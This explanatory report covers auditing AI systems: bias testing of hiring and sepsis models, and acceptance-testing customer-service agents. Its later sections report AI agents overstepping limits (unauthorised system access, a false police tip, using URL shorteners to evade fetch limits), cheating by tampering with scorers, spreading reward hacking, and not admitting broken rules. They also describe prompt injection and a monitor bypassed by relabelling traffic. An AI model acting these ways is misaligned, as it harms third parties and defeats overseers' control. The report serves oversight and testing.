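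A federal change may also create a technical problem for the law. New York takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that larger private employers have sent to the EEOC every year since 1966. On 21 July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the report (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60*). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. The EEOC (2026) took comments until 24 August. If it completes the repeal, the city's definition will refer to a reporting duty that no longer exists, so the city would be wise to list the categories in its own rules.

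### Changing only the name

Pass rates are hard to compare when applicants' qualifications differ. A paired test removes those differences by giving the tool two copies of the same application that differ only in the applicant's name or stated group. Economists used this method on human employers long before it was used on AI. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. The 2026 study gave language models identical résumés under male and female names, asked questions such as how qualified each candidate was, and tried to reduce the bias by rewording the instructions.

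*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), one of the largest recent tests, used 6,006 real job postings and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name, and the candidates' schools and past employers matched the posting's area and industry. A sample this large can detect a difference of about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, so a statistically significant result may be too small to affect many applicants. The size of the effect therefore matters more than the p-value.

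For a 2025 paper in PNAS Nexus, Jiafu An and colleagues had five language models, all now old, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men but gave Black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that this could change an applicant's chance of being hired by a modest one to three percentage points. If 30% of white applicants pass, a three-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. An employer would need about 3,500 applicants from each group to detect that gap by comparing pass rates.

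The direction of the bias depends on the model. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to identical résumés without them. The faster of its Gemini models gave an underqualified résumé a lower score when it had any name, male or female. The faster Claude model gave a well-qualified résumé a higher score when it had any name, male or female. A DeepSeek model rated that well-qualified résumé higher only under female names, and a ChatGPT model rated the underqualified one higher only under Black names. An employer therefore cannot assume that a published result applies to its vendor's tool, and it should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

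An employer can run such a test with its own past applications, once it has removed anything that identifies the applicants. For each application, it creates versions with names from different groups and submits them in random order. It needs many names for each group, or it will measure the effect of the name "Emily" instead of the effect of a woman's name. It should also submit some identical copies, because a language model can give the same text different scores.

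Suppose an employer submits 1,000 pairs of applications, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. In 60 pairs, the two applications get different decisions. The man passes and the woman fails in 40 of these, and the reverse happens in 20. If the tool treated the names alike, the 60 would split roughly evenly. The test statistic is (40 − 20) ÷ √60, or about 2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If 300 of the men pass, 280 of the women do, a gap of two percentage points. Detecting a gap that size between separate groups of real applicants would take about 8,000 people in each group.

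The total of 60 changed decisions matters as well as how they split. If they had split 30 and 30, the average bias would be zero, but 6% of the decisions would still depend on a name or on random variation. The identical copies would help to tell these two causes apart. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tested names from eight combinations of race and sex. It attributes some of this instability to the evaluative wording models use when they summarise a résumé, which varies with the name.

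### Why a clean paired test is not enough

The labels in *Bias in the Tails* describe the race or sex that a name signals, not anyone's actual race or sex. A name may also suggest age, class or religion, which may affect the tool's output. Many Black applicants have names that the model would not associate with any group.

A bigger problem is that real applicants differ in more than their names. A tool may mark people down for a career break, a women's college, a postcode or a part-time job. In a paired test that changes only the name, both copies contain the same career break, so the tool marks both down equally and passes. If the vendor deleted names before scoring, its tool would pass every name test, however much it penalised career breaks. The employer can also vary these other details one at a time, but only those it thinks to test.

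A paired test is best for details that should make no difference to the result. If a hospital changes only the sex in the record of a patient with chest pain, a different result is not necessarily wrong, because the risk of a heart attack may really be different. Lenders have a similar difficulty with postcodes, because changing an applicant's address changes both their likely race and the local housing market.

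A clean paired test shows only that the tool's output does not depend on the details the tester changed, so it should not reassure an employer whose impact ratio is 0.73.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Local validation means testing a purchased tool on the deployer's own population and under its own conditions. Its best-known lesson comes from a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the tool in 2018 to score each hospital patient's risk. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

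Researchers usually judge such scores by the area under the curve, or AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83 for its tool. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that it reached 0.63 on their own patients. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Outside tests of that version ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

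Epic's sepsis prediction tool had design faults that a buyer could have asked about. One input was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspects an infection. Epic had also checked the tool's predictions against a record of sepsis that did not follow the clinical definition.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital adjusts to its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They used patients who came after each system had installed the new version, not the old records on which it had been adjusted. It beat the first version everywhere, and Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were realistic. The tool still behaved very differently from one place to the next:

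| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, first version across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | | | |
| AUROC, second version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of the cases counted | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Michigan would have caught fewer cases than it expected with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14. MetroHealth has the best AUROC but not the most reliable alerts, because sepsis is rarest there and AUROC does not account for how common the illness is.

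The last row covers patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. On Epic's advice, the test did not count the tool's scores from that period. At Michigan this removed almost a third of the cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. A hospital that sees only "60%" in a vendor's report should ask which patients the vendor counted.

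How testers count predictions matters just as much. The tool recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. In the figures above, a patient's sepsis counts as predicted if any score crossed the threshold before it set in, even days earlier. If a high score counts as correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, the AUROC at Michigan falls to 0.75, and staff would have to assess 69 alerts to find one true case, compared with 24 at Emory. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals test the tool locally and silence repeat alerts.

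As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Local validation compares the tool with a record of what happened, which may share the tool's bias. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But because health systems had spent less on Black patients, those patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. A hospital that validated the tool against its own spending records would have missed this bias. The researchers calculated that correcting it would raise the Black share of patients who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

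The sepsis research has a milder form of this problem. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors took a sample of body fluid to look for infection and gave antibiotics. If doctors are slower to suspect infection in one group of patients, some of those patients will never be recorded as cases, and the tool would appear to perform well for that group even if it missed them. The researchers compared the tool's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found that it was closely related to how common sepsis was in each group, but that rate depends on the same record. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tests whether the results hold when the definition changes.

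Employers' records can be a poor basis for testing a hiring tool. If managers rate women lower for the same work, a tool that predicts ratings will score women lower, and comparing its scores with later ratings will make it look accurate. Employers also have ratings only for the people they hired. Since nearly all of these people had high scores, the scores will seem to have little connection with performance, even if the tool is good at screening out weak applicants.

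A deployer can reduce the problem by checking the scores against an outcome that depends less on opinion, such as deaths or intensive care admissions for a hospital, or sales figures for some employers. It can also let a small random sample through regardless of score, as with the council's benefit claims, although a lender will lose money on some of those loans.

### How many hospitals check

Most American hospitals that use predictive models buy some of them. In January 2025, researchers led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota published an analysis of a 2023 survey of 2,425 acute-care hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of these, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI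 models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to test their models, while those that relied on outside developers were less likely to, according to the University of Minnesota.

Newer figures look much better. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and 80% of those used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. HIT Consultant's *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains* reports that 82% evaluated for accuracy and 74% for bias. But a hospital that tested one model out of 20 may count towards those percentages. ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), the government brief behind the figures, reports that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models. The hospitals also reported on themselves, and neither survey establishes how thorough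 the tests were. Recalculating a vendor's AUROC on last year's patients might count as a test of accuracy.

### When nobody recorded the group

Every comparison between groups, except a paired test, requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Many employers do not record their applicants' race and sex. American lenders generally may not ask borrowers their race, except on mortgage applications.

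Asking people is the most accurate method where the law allows it. The employer should make the question voluntary, explain why it is asking, and keep the answers away from recruiters. The vendor does not need the answers either, because the employer can get the scores with applicant numbers and match them to the answers itself. This would also help an employer in the EU meet the conditions of Article 4a.

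Some people will not answer, and they may differ from those who do. In the first example, suppose another 40 applicants left the question about sex blank and all 40 passed. If they were all men, the impact ratio for women would be 0.60. If they were all women, the women's pass rate would be slightly higher than the men's. An employer can calculate both extremes, and if they lead to different conclusions, it needs more answers.

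The alternative is to estimate each person's group from their name and address. The usual American method, Bayesian improved surname geocoding, starts with census figures on the racial makeup of people with a given surname, then adjusts for where the person lives. If half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, the starting probability that the person is Black is 50%. If one in 10,000 Black Americans and one in 40,000 white Americans live in the person's neighbourhood, a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live there. The probability that the person is Black becomes (0.5 × 4) ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%.

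Errors in the estimates can distort the result in either direction. Randomly putting people in the wrong group shrinks the measured gap. Suppose 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants pass, and a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other. The measured rates will be 28% and 22%, so a true impact ratio of 0.67 will look like 0.79.

The errors are often systematic, because the method is more likely to mistake Black people for white if they live in mostly white neighbourhoods. Imagine a lender that approves 120 of 300 white applicants and 26 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.65. Sixty of the Black applicants live in mostly Black areas, and the lender approves 12 of them. The other 40 live elsewhere and are better off, and the lender approves 14 of them. If the method counts those 40 as white, the measured approval rates are 20% for Black applicants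 and 39% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.51, so the lender would overestimate its disparity.

New York does not allow its audits to use estimates of applicants' race or sex. This keeps estimation errors out of the published ratios, but it also gives employers a reason not to ask for that information, because an employer that never collected it can have its tool audited on test data instead. Estimates are more useful as a first warning. A lender that finds a large estimated gap should look for the cause, but a small gap does not rule out a problem unless the lender has checked its estimates against people whose race it knows, such as its mortgage applicants.

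## Checking the safety of assistants and agents

A tool that ranks applicants returns a score, so the employer knows in advance what to check. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no fixed task. An organisation can use one as an assistant that answers customers, or as an agent that reads email and looks up and changes records. Users can type anything, and an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the agent will read. The vendor may replace the model within months. An agent's mistakes also take effect immediately, whereas a recruiter can ignore a bad score.

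The deployer has to run the system and see what it does, because seeing the training data would not help much. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes the data for one of the company's smaller models as "a proprietary mix" that includes public internet text up to February 2025 and material from third parties. Nobody could read all of it and predict how the model would answer an angry tenant.

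### Tests that only one side can run

Some tests need access that customers do not have. To learn whether a model could attack a computer network, testers switch off the safeguards that normally block such requests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, did this for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and warned that the results do not reflect public deployment. Customers also see only the finished model, whereas the vendor can watch its behaviour change during training, for instance if it starts to satisfy an automatic grader without doing the task.

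The deployer controls its own instructions, records, connected tools and users, which the vendor cannot test. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an office assistant called Atlas, with access to staff messages, calendars and research files. Its instructions included "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found conflicting results in a safety evaluation, raised them with the team, and then decided to email Anthropic's chief executive. Some employers would welcome this and others would be horrified. It depended on the instruction to do the right thing and a working email account, both of which the deployer chooses.

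### An acceptance test

Suppose a housing association, a non-profit landlord, wants an agent to handle tenants' emails. The agent can read tenancy records, send replies and book repairs.

The association begins by listing the outcomes it wants to avoid. The agent might reveal one tenant's debts to another, give wrong advice about eviction, overlook a report of a gas leak, cancel a repair without being asked, or obey an instruction hidden in an attachment. It can find others in published incidents. Anthropic mentions agents that altered records or hid a change to code. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user-reported incidents, none of them verified. About 43% involve "overeagerness", 17% destructive actions and 7% unauthorised access. Nobody knows how many agents were running without incident, so the collection shows what can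 go wrong but not how often.

The association then draws a random sample of old emails to use as test cases, replaces the names, and writes some deliberately difficult ones, such as a message from a tenant asking about a neighbour's rent. It should report the results for the two sets separately, because only the random sample can show how often the agent fails in ordinary work.

The agent should work on a copy of the records, with tools that log each action without carrying it out. Someone has to check that the copy is cut off from the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

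The association also has to run the difficult cases many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise that UK AISI gave to Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong in one run and a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong in five.

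### Grading the runs

Staff then read the transcripts and mark each run as a pass or a failure. Many testers use another language model as a grader, since it can read thousands of transcripts overnight, but automated graders miss things. UK AISI tested its grader on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every instance of successful cheating that its tool detected, which removes false positives but cannot reveal cheating that the tool overlooked.

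The association can't rely on asking the model whether it broke the rules, either. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's study, says that models that had broken the rules did not always admit it.

Spot checks give limited assurance. Suppose an automated grader finds no failures in 300 transcripts, and staff read 100 of them at random and find none either. Up to seven of the other 200 could still be failures, or over 2% of the total. To claim a failure rate below 1%, staff have to read all 300. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours, a modest amount of work for a system that will write to every tenant. The automated grader is more useful later, for frequent repeat tests, once staff know how many of the failures they found it would have caught.

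### How many clean runs are enough

By the 3/*n* rule, the association needs about 300 clean runs (299 by exact calculation) to claim a failure rate below 1%. If it allows a few failures, it needs more runs:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to claim under 1%, with 95% confidence | Chance that an agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
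| 3 | 773 | 93% |

The smallest test would reject a good agent almost half the time. The association has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans 299 runs, sees a failure and then extends the test to 473, it has given the agent a second chance, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Each run must also use a different email. Suppose the agent always mishandles one kind of email, which makes up 2% of those it receives. If the association tests 30 emails ten times each, there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 is of that kind, in which case all 300 runs could be clean. With 300 different emails, the chance of missing that kind is about 0.2%.

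Whether 1% is good enough depends on the harm. If tenants send 400 emails a day, a 1% failure rate means four bad replies a day. That may be tolerable when the mistake is a wrong office opening time, but not when the agent misses a gas leak or discloses a tenant's debt. To show that the agent discloses debts in fewer than one in 10,000 emails, the association would need to test it on about 30,000 different emails, read every reply and find no disclosures. Testing is too weak a safeguard against harms like these, so the association has to make the agent unable to cause them.

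### After each change

The association should rerun the test whenever the vendor replaces the model and whenever the association edits its own instructions or connects a new tool. It needs the contractual notice of changes to know when the vendor has replaced the model. Each rerun should include some new emails. If staff rewrote the instructions until the agent handled all the old emails, a clean result on those shows only that the instructions work for them.

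The product that employees use in a browser may change even without the announcement of a new model. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company periodically updates the standing instructions for its chat apps, but these updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. A trial in the chat app is therefore not a test of an agent that a supplier has built on the API, even if both use the same model.

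### Using published results

Published tests can help a deployer choose a model before it builds anything. System cards cover risks that a customer can't test, and vendors sometimes admit in them where their tests fell short. The software developer Simon Willison quotes one such admission from the Haiku 4.5 card of October 2025. Anthropic had tested whether the model would blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime, but left out the full results. The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic doubted that its behaviour in them was representative. A deployer can test with real tenants' emails, which a model is less likely to recognise as tests.

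Independent trackers let deployers compare vendors. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. Across 20 models, cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

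A deployer could reasonably rule out a model with a cheating rate of 50% or 60%, but smaller differences between models are weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, presumably has a wide interval too. Each score is also an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a low score could mislead a deployer whose work resembles that one scenario.

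The best model also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The housing association's agent reads emails and attachments from strangers all day, so the prompt injection ranking matters more for it than the cheating ranking.

A model's failure rate can vary greatly with the test setting. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records a total failure rate of 0.8% in one test of harmful actions. In another test, which used coding sessions and supplied the start of the model's response, the model acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time.

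Other agents can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A deployer that lets agents read each other's work therefore has to test them as a team, and should probably remove rejected work from the shared record.

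### The actions that Anthropic missed

On 9 October 2026 the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about things that Claude models had done on real websites and systems. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. The company sorted the actions into four groups:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
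- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using URL shortening services to evade limits on the tool that fetches web pages

In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

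The model sent the tip on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when the company told them in October, and then found it in their records, marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact, but it switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

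In September, Anthropic had written that the misaligned behaviour in its cybersecurity incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use. The October cases do not quite contradict that, since the company considers them significantly less severe than the break-ins. But PyTorchKR (2026) notes in its Korean summary that the cases described in detail came from harmless work such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms. A deployer would therefore have been wrong to read the September statement as a general reassurance about such work.

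The company had also missed one of the break-ins. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside research organisation, staff discovered a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The company had complete logs, its own models to read them and strong reason to look, yet it took months to find some of what its models had done. Its openness should not count against it when compared with vendors that have published less, and its newest models did well in Gray Swan's test. But a deployer can't assume that a vendor would notice a problem and warn it in time.

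### Limiting what an agent can do

According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network limits. The company also accepts that people give agents vague tasks every day. Better instructions are worth writing, but an agent may misread or work around them. If the browser had been unable to submit forms, the false tip could not have reached the police, however the model interpreted its instructions.

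Limiting permissions is therefore the deployer's surest safeguard. The housing association can let the agent open only the record that belongs to the sender's email address, so that it cannot reveal another tenant's debts. The agent can propose cancellations for staff to confirm. A keyword filter that the agent cannot switch off can send any email that mentions gas straight to a person. None of these measures requires the vendor's help or knowledge of the training data.

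The limits on an agent also need testing. A rule that inspects only the address an agent submits may miss where a shortened URL leads, so blocking the connection itself is safer. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang, a researcher at a security company, reports telling five leading models to cheat and adding one fixed rule that checked their use of tools. The rule cut successful cheating by roughly 79%, leaving about a fifth of it, and the company has an interest in that result.

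An agent that is only permitted to draft replies saves less time than one that can send them, and staff who approve hundreds of good drafts will start to approve them without reading. It makes sense to require human approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling a tenancy, and to let the agent do the rest.

### Legal responsibility for a chatbot's answers

Limiting an agent's tools does not prevent it from giving wrong information. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal for small claims, issued the best-known ruling on this, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page on the same site where the airline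 stated that it gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and the airline refused.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline was liable even though another page had the correct information, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

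Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and the airline had given the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Because the claim depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care, records of a proper acceptance test might have helped its defence. But a test that covered refunds could well have exposed the wrong answer, and the airline would have been worse off if it had known about the error and done nothing.

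In a later case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court instead ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the plaintiff, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that the answers could be wrong and did not believe this one, and the court found that a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken it as fact. The court also found no proof of negligence or harm.

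The two cases differ mainly in whether the user had good reason to rely on the answer. A customer who asks an airline's own chatbot about the airline's fares has very good reason to. A warning that "answers may be inaccurate" would probably protect a deployer less than it protected OpenAI, particularly if the chatbot has replaced the staff whom customers used to ask. For refunds, deadlines and prices, it is safer for the chatbot to display the relevant paragraph of the company's policy word for word. The acceptance test can then check that it picks the right paragraph.

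## Outside evaluators and the dispute over access

Many deployers lack the staff to read 300 transcripts or recruit people to walk past a camera, and those that can do so have an interest in finding that their purchase works. An independent evaluator can help with both problems if the vendor cooperates. Since 2024, researchers, vendors and governments have argued about how much of a system an evaluator needs to see.

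### The case for more than outputs

Much of the debate starts from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that rigorous auditors need access to the model itself, as well as the ability to query it, and information about how the developer made it, including the training data, code and internal test results.

Their main objection to output testing is that a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Someone with access to the model itself can calculate which small change to an input would shift the output most, and repeat this until the system fails. They also give the example of testing whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A tester who sees only outputs can do no more than collect conversations in which it didn't pander. With access to the model, the tester could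 check whether its internal state holds any trace of the user's politics. If it doesn't, the chatbot can't be tailoring its answers to them. They admit that the tools for reading a model's internal state are still imperfect.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider access to a system's outputs the minimum needed for an informative audit. They also see advantages in this access, because outputs are evidence of how the system behaves in practice and are less risky to share than the model.

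These positions mostly concern different questions. To measure how often a ranking tool rejects women, an evaluator needs the tool's outputs and the applicants' sex, but those outputs help little in ruling out a rare failure that nobody has thought of.

### Audits of the largest developers

Most proposals since then concern the companies that build the most capable models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

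*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside developers' offices with access like that of employees. In a pilot in March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitors. An evaluator with access only to the model's answers could not have found this. A second team had six days at OpenAI to investigate a break-in by the company's models, but could not query the model involved. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host such evaluators.

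These arrangements examine how developers manage their own use of AI, so they help deployers only indirectly. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that the emerging evaluation system is being built around developers' questions, while the organisations that deploy AI rarely have the information they need to evaluate it. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm and could not give state auditors complete or timely answers. They propose requiring developers to share information with evaluators of deployed systems under confidentiality rules, with an arbitrator to settle disputes.

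American states have moved part of the way:

- California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators seek an official designation but does not require anyone to hire them.
- Connecticut will approve up to five evaluators in a pilot.
- Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers and only for catastrophic risks.

None of these laws, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, makes the vendor of a hiring tool open it to a customer's evaluator.

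Evaluators are also writing standards for themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies from ten members including Britain, the United States and the EU, has published best practice for third-party evaluators. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, giving enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developers.

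A deployer that commissions an evaluation can follow Kalkar and colleagues by requiring the report to state what the evaluator could not assess because the vendor withheld something, and by accepting "insufficient evidence" as a finding. Otherwise a vendor could improve its result by withholding evidence.

### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who probe a model risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Many have therefore called for a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects people who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would grant this protection only to testers who follow established good practice, so that it does not excuse careless damage. A June 2026 discussion draft in Congress would protect licensed evaluators of frontier models from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct.

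A deployer can arrange some of this protection by contract. The contract should extend the deployer's right to test to its contractors, and the vendor should promise not to suspend the account or sue over tests within an agreed scope. But the vendor cannot waive other people's rights, so an evaluator is still liable if an attack on an agent reaches a third party's server, or if the evaluator handles real applicants' data carelessly.

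### The vendors' reasons for refusing

NEC withheld its training data from the court in *Bridges* as commercially sensitive. This is a good reason not to give a dataset to every customer, since some may also deal with rivals. But companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under strict terms, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may be a bigger risk, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

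Protecting personal data is a stronger reason to withhold training data for face recognition, because the training set consists of photographs of people who never agreed to let a police force examine them. Developers typically collect these photographs from the internet, so a vendor may also be reluctant because it doubts its own right to hold them. The privacy objection does not apply to counts of people in each demographic group, and a confidentiality agreement with one evaluator reduces the risk of sharing the rest of the data.

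The security objection is strongest for a model's weights. A thief could run the model without its safeguards, or use it to calculate inputs that fool the vendor's product. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls leaks by evaluators unlikely but possible, and suggests precautions such as dividing duties among several people. Developers can also let evaluators analyse the model through an interface that prevents them from copying it. Testing outputs is less risky because it uses access the customer already has.

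Hosting evaluators does take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. A vendor with 500 customers cannot host 500 teams, but it could host one and share the results with all its customers. Running a few thousand extra test cases costs the vendor very little.

Together these reasons justify refusing to hand the training data to each buyer. They do not justify refusing a test of outputs.

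### What training data would reveal

Most obviously, outputs cannot reveal the cause of a disparity. Suppose a test finds that facial recognition software misidentifies Black women more often than white men. The vendor may have trained it on too few photographs of Black women, or on photographs of them that were blurred or had the wrong names attached. An evaluator with the training data could check for each of these problems, and the vendor could correct the fault and retrain the software.

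The data can certainly be the cause. *Frequency Matters* (2025) compared a model trained on a dataset with four ethnic groups in equal numbers with others that had one group missing. Accuracy on the missing group fell drastically. But counting the photographs is a poor way to predict the result. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on all four. The models had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person:

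| Group in the training data | Accuracy on African faces | On Asian faces | On Caucasian faces | On Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

Models trained only on African or Caucasian faces did better on Asian faces than the model trained on Asian faces. This may be partly because Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training set than in the test set, a difference that a table of head counts would not have shown.

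Gwilliam and colleagues also trained on mixtures of the four groups. Equal shares produced a gap of 9.0 percentage points between the best and worst groups, and raising the African share to 30% narrowed it to 7.6. That difference is weak evidence because each figure appears to come from a single training run, and results vary between runs. They concluded that balance can help but is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for equal results.

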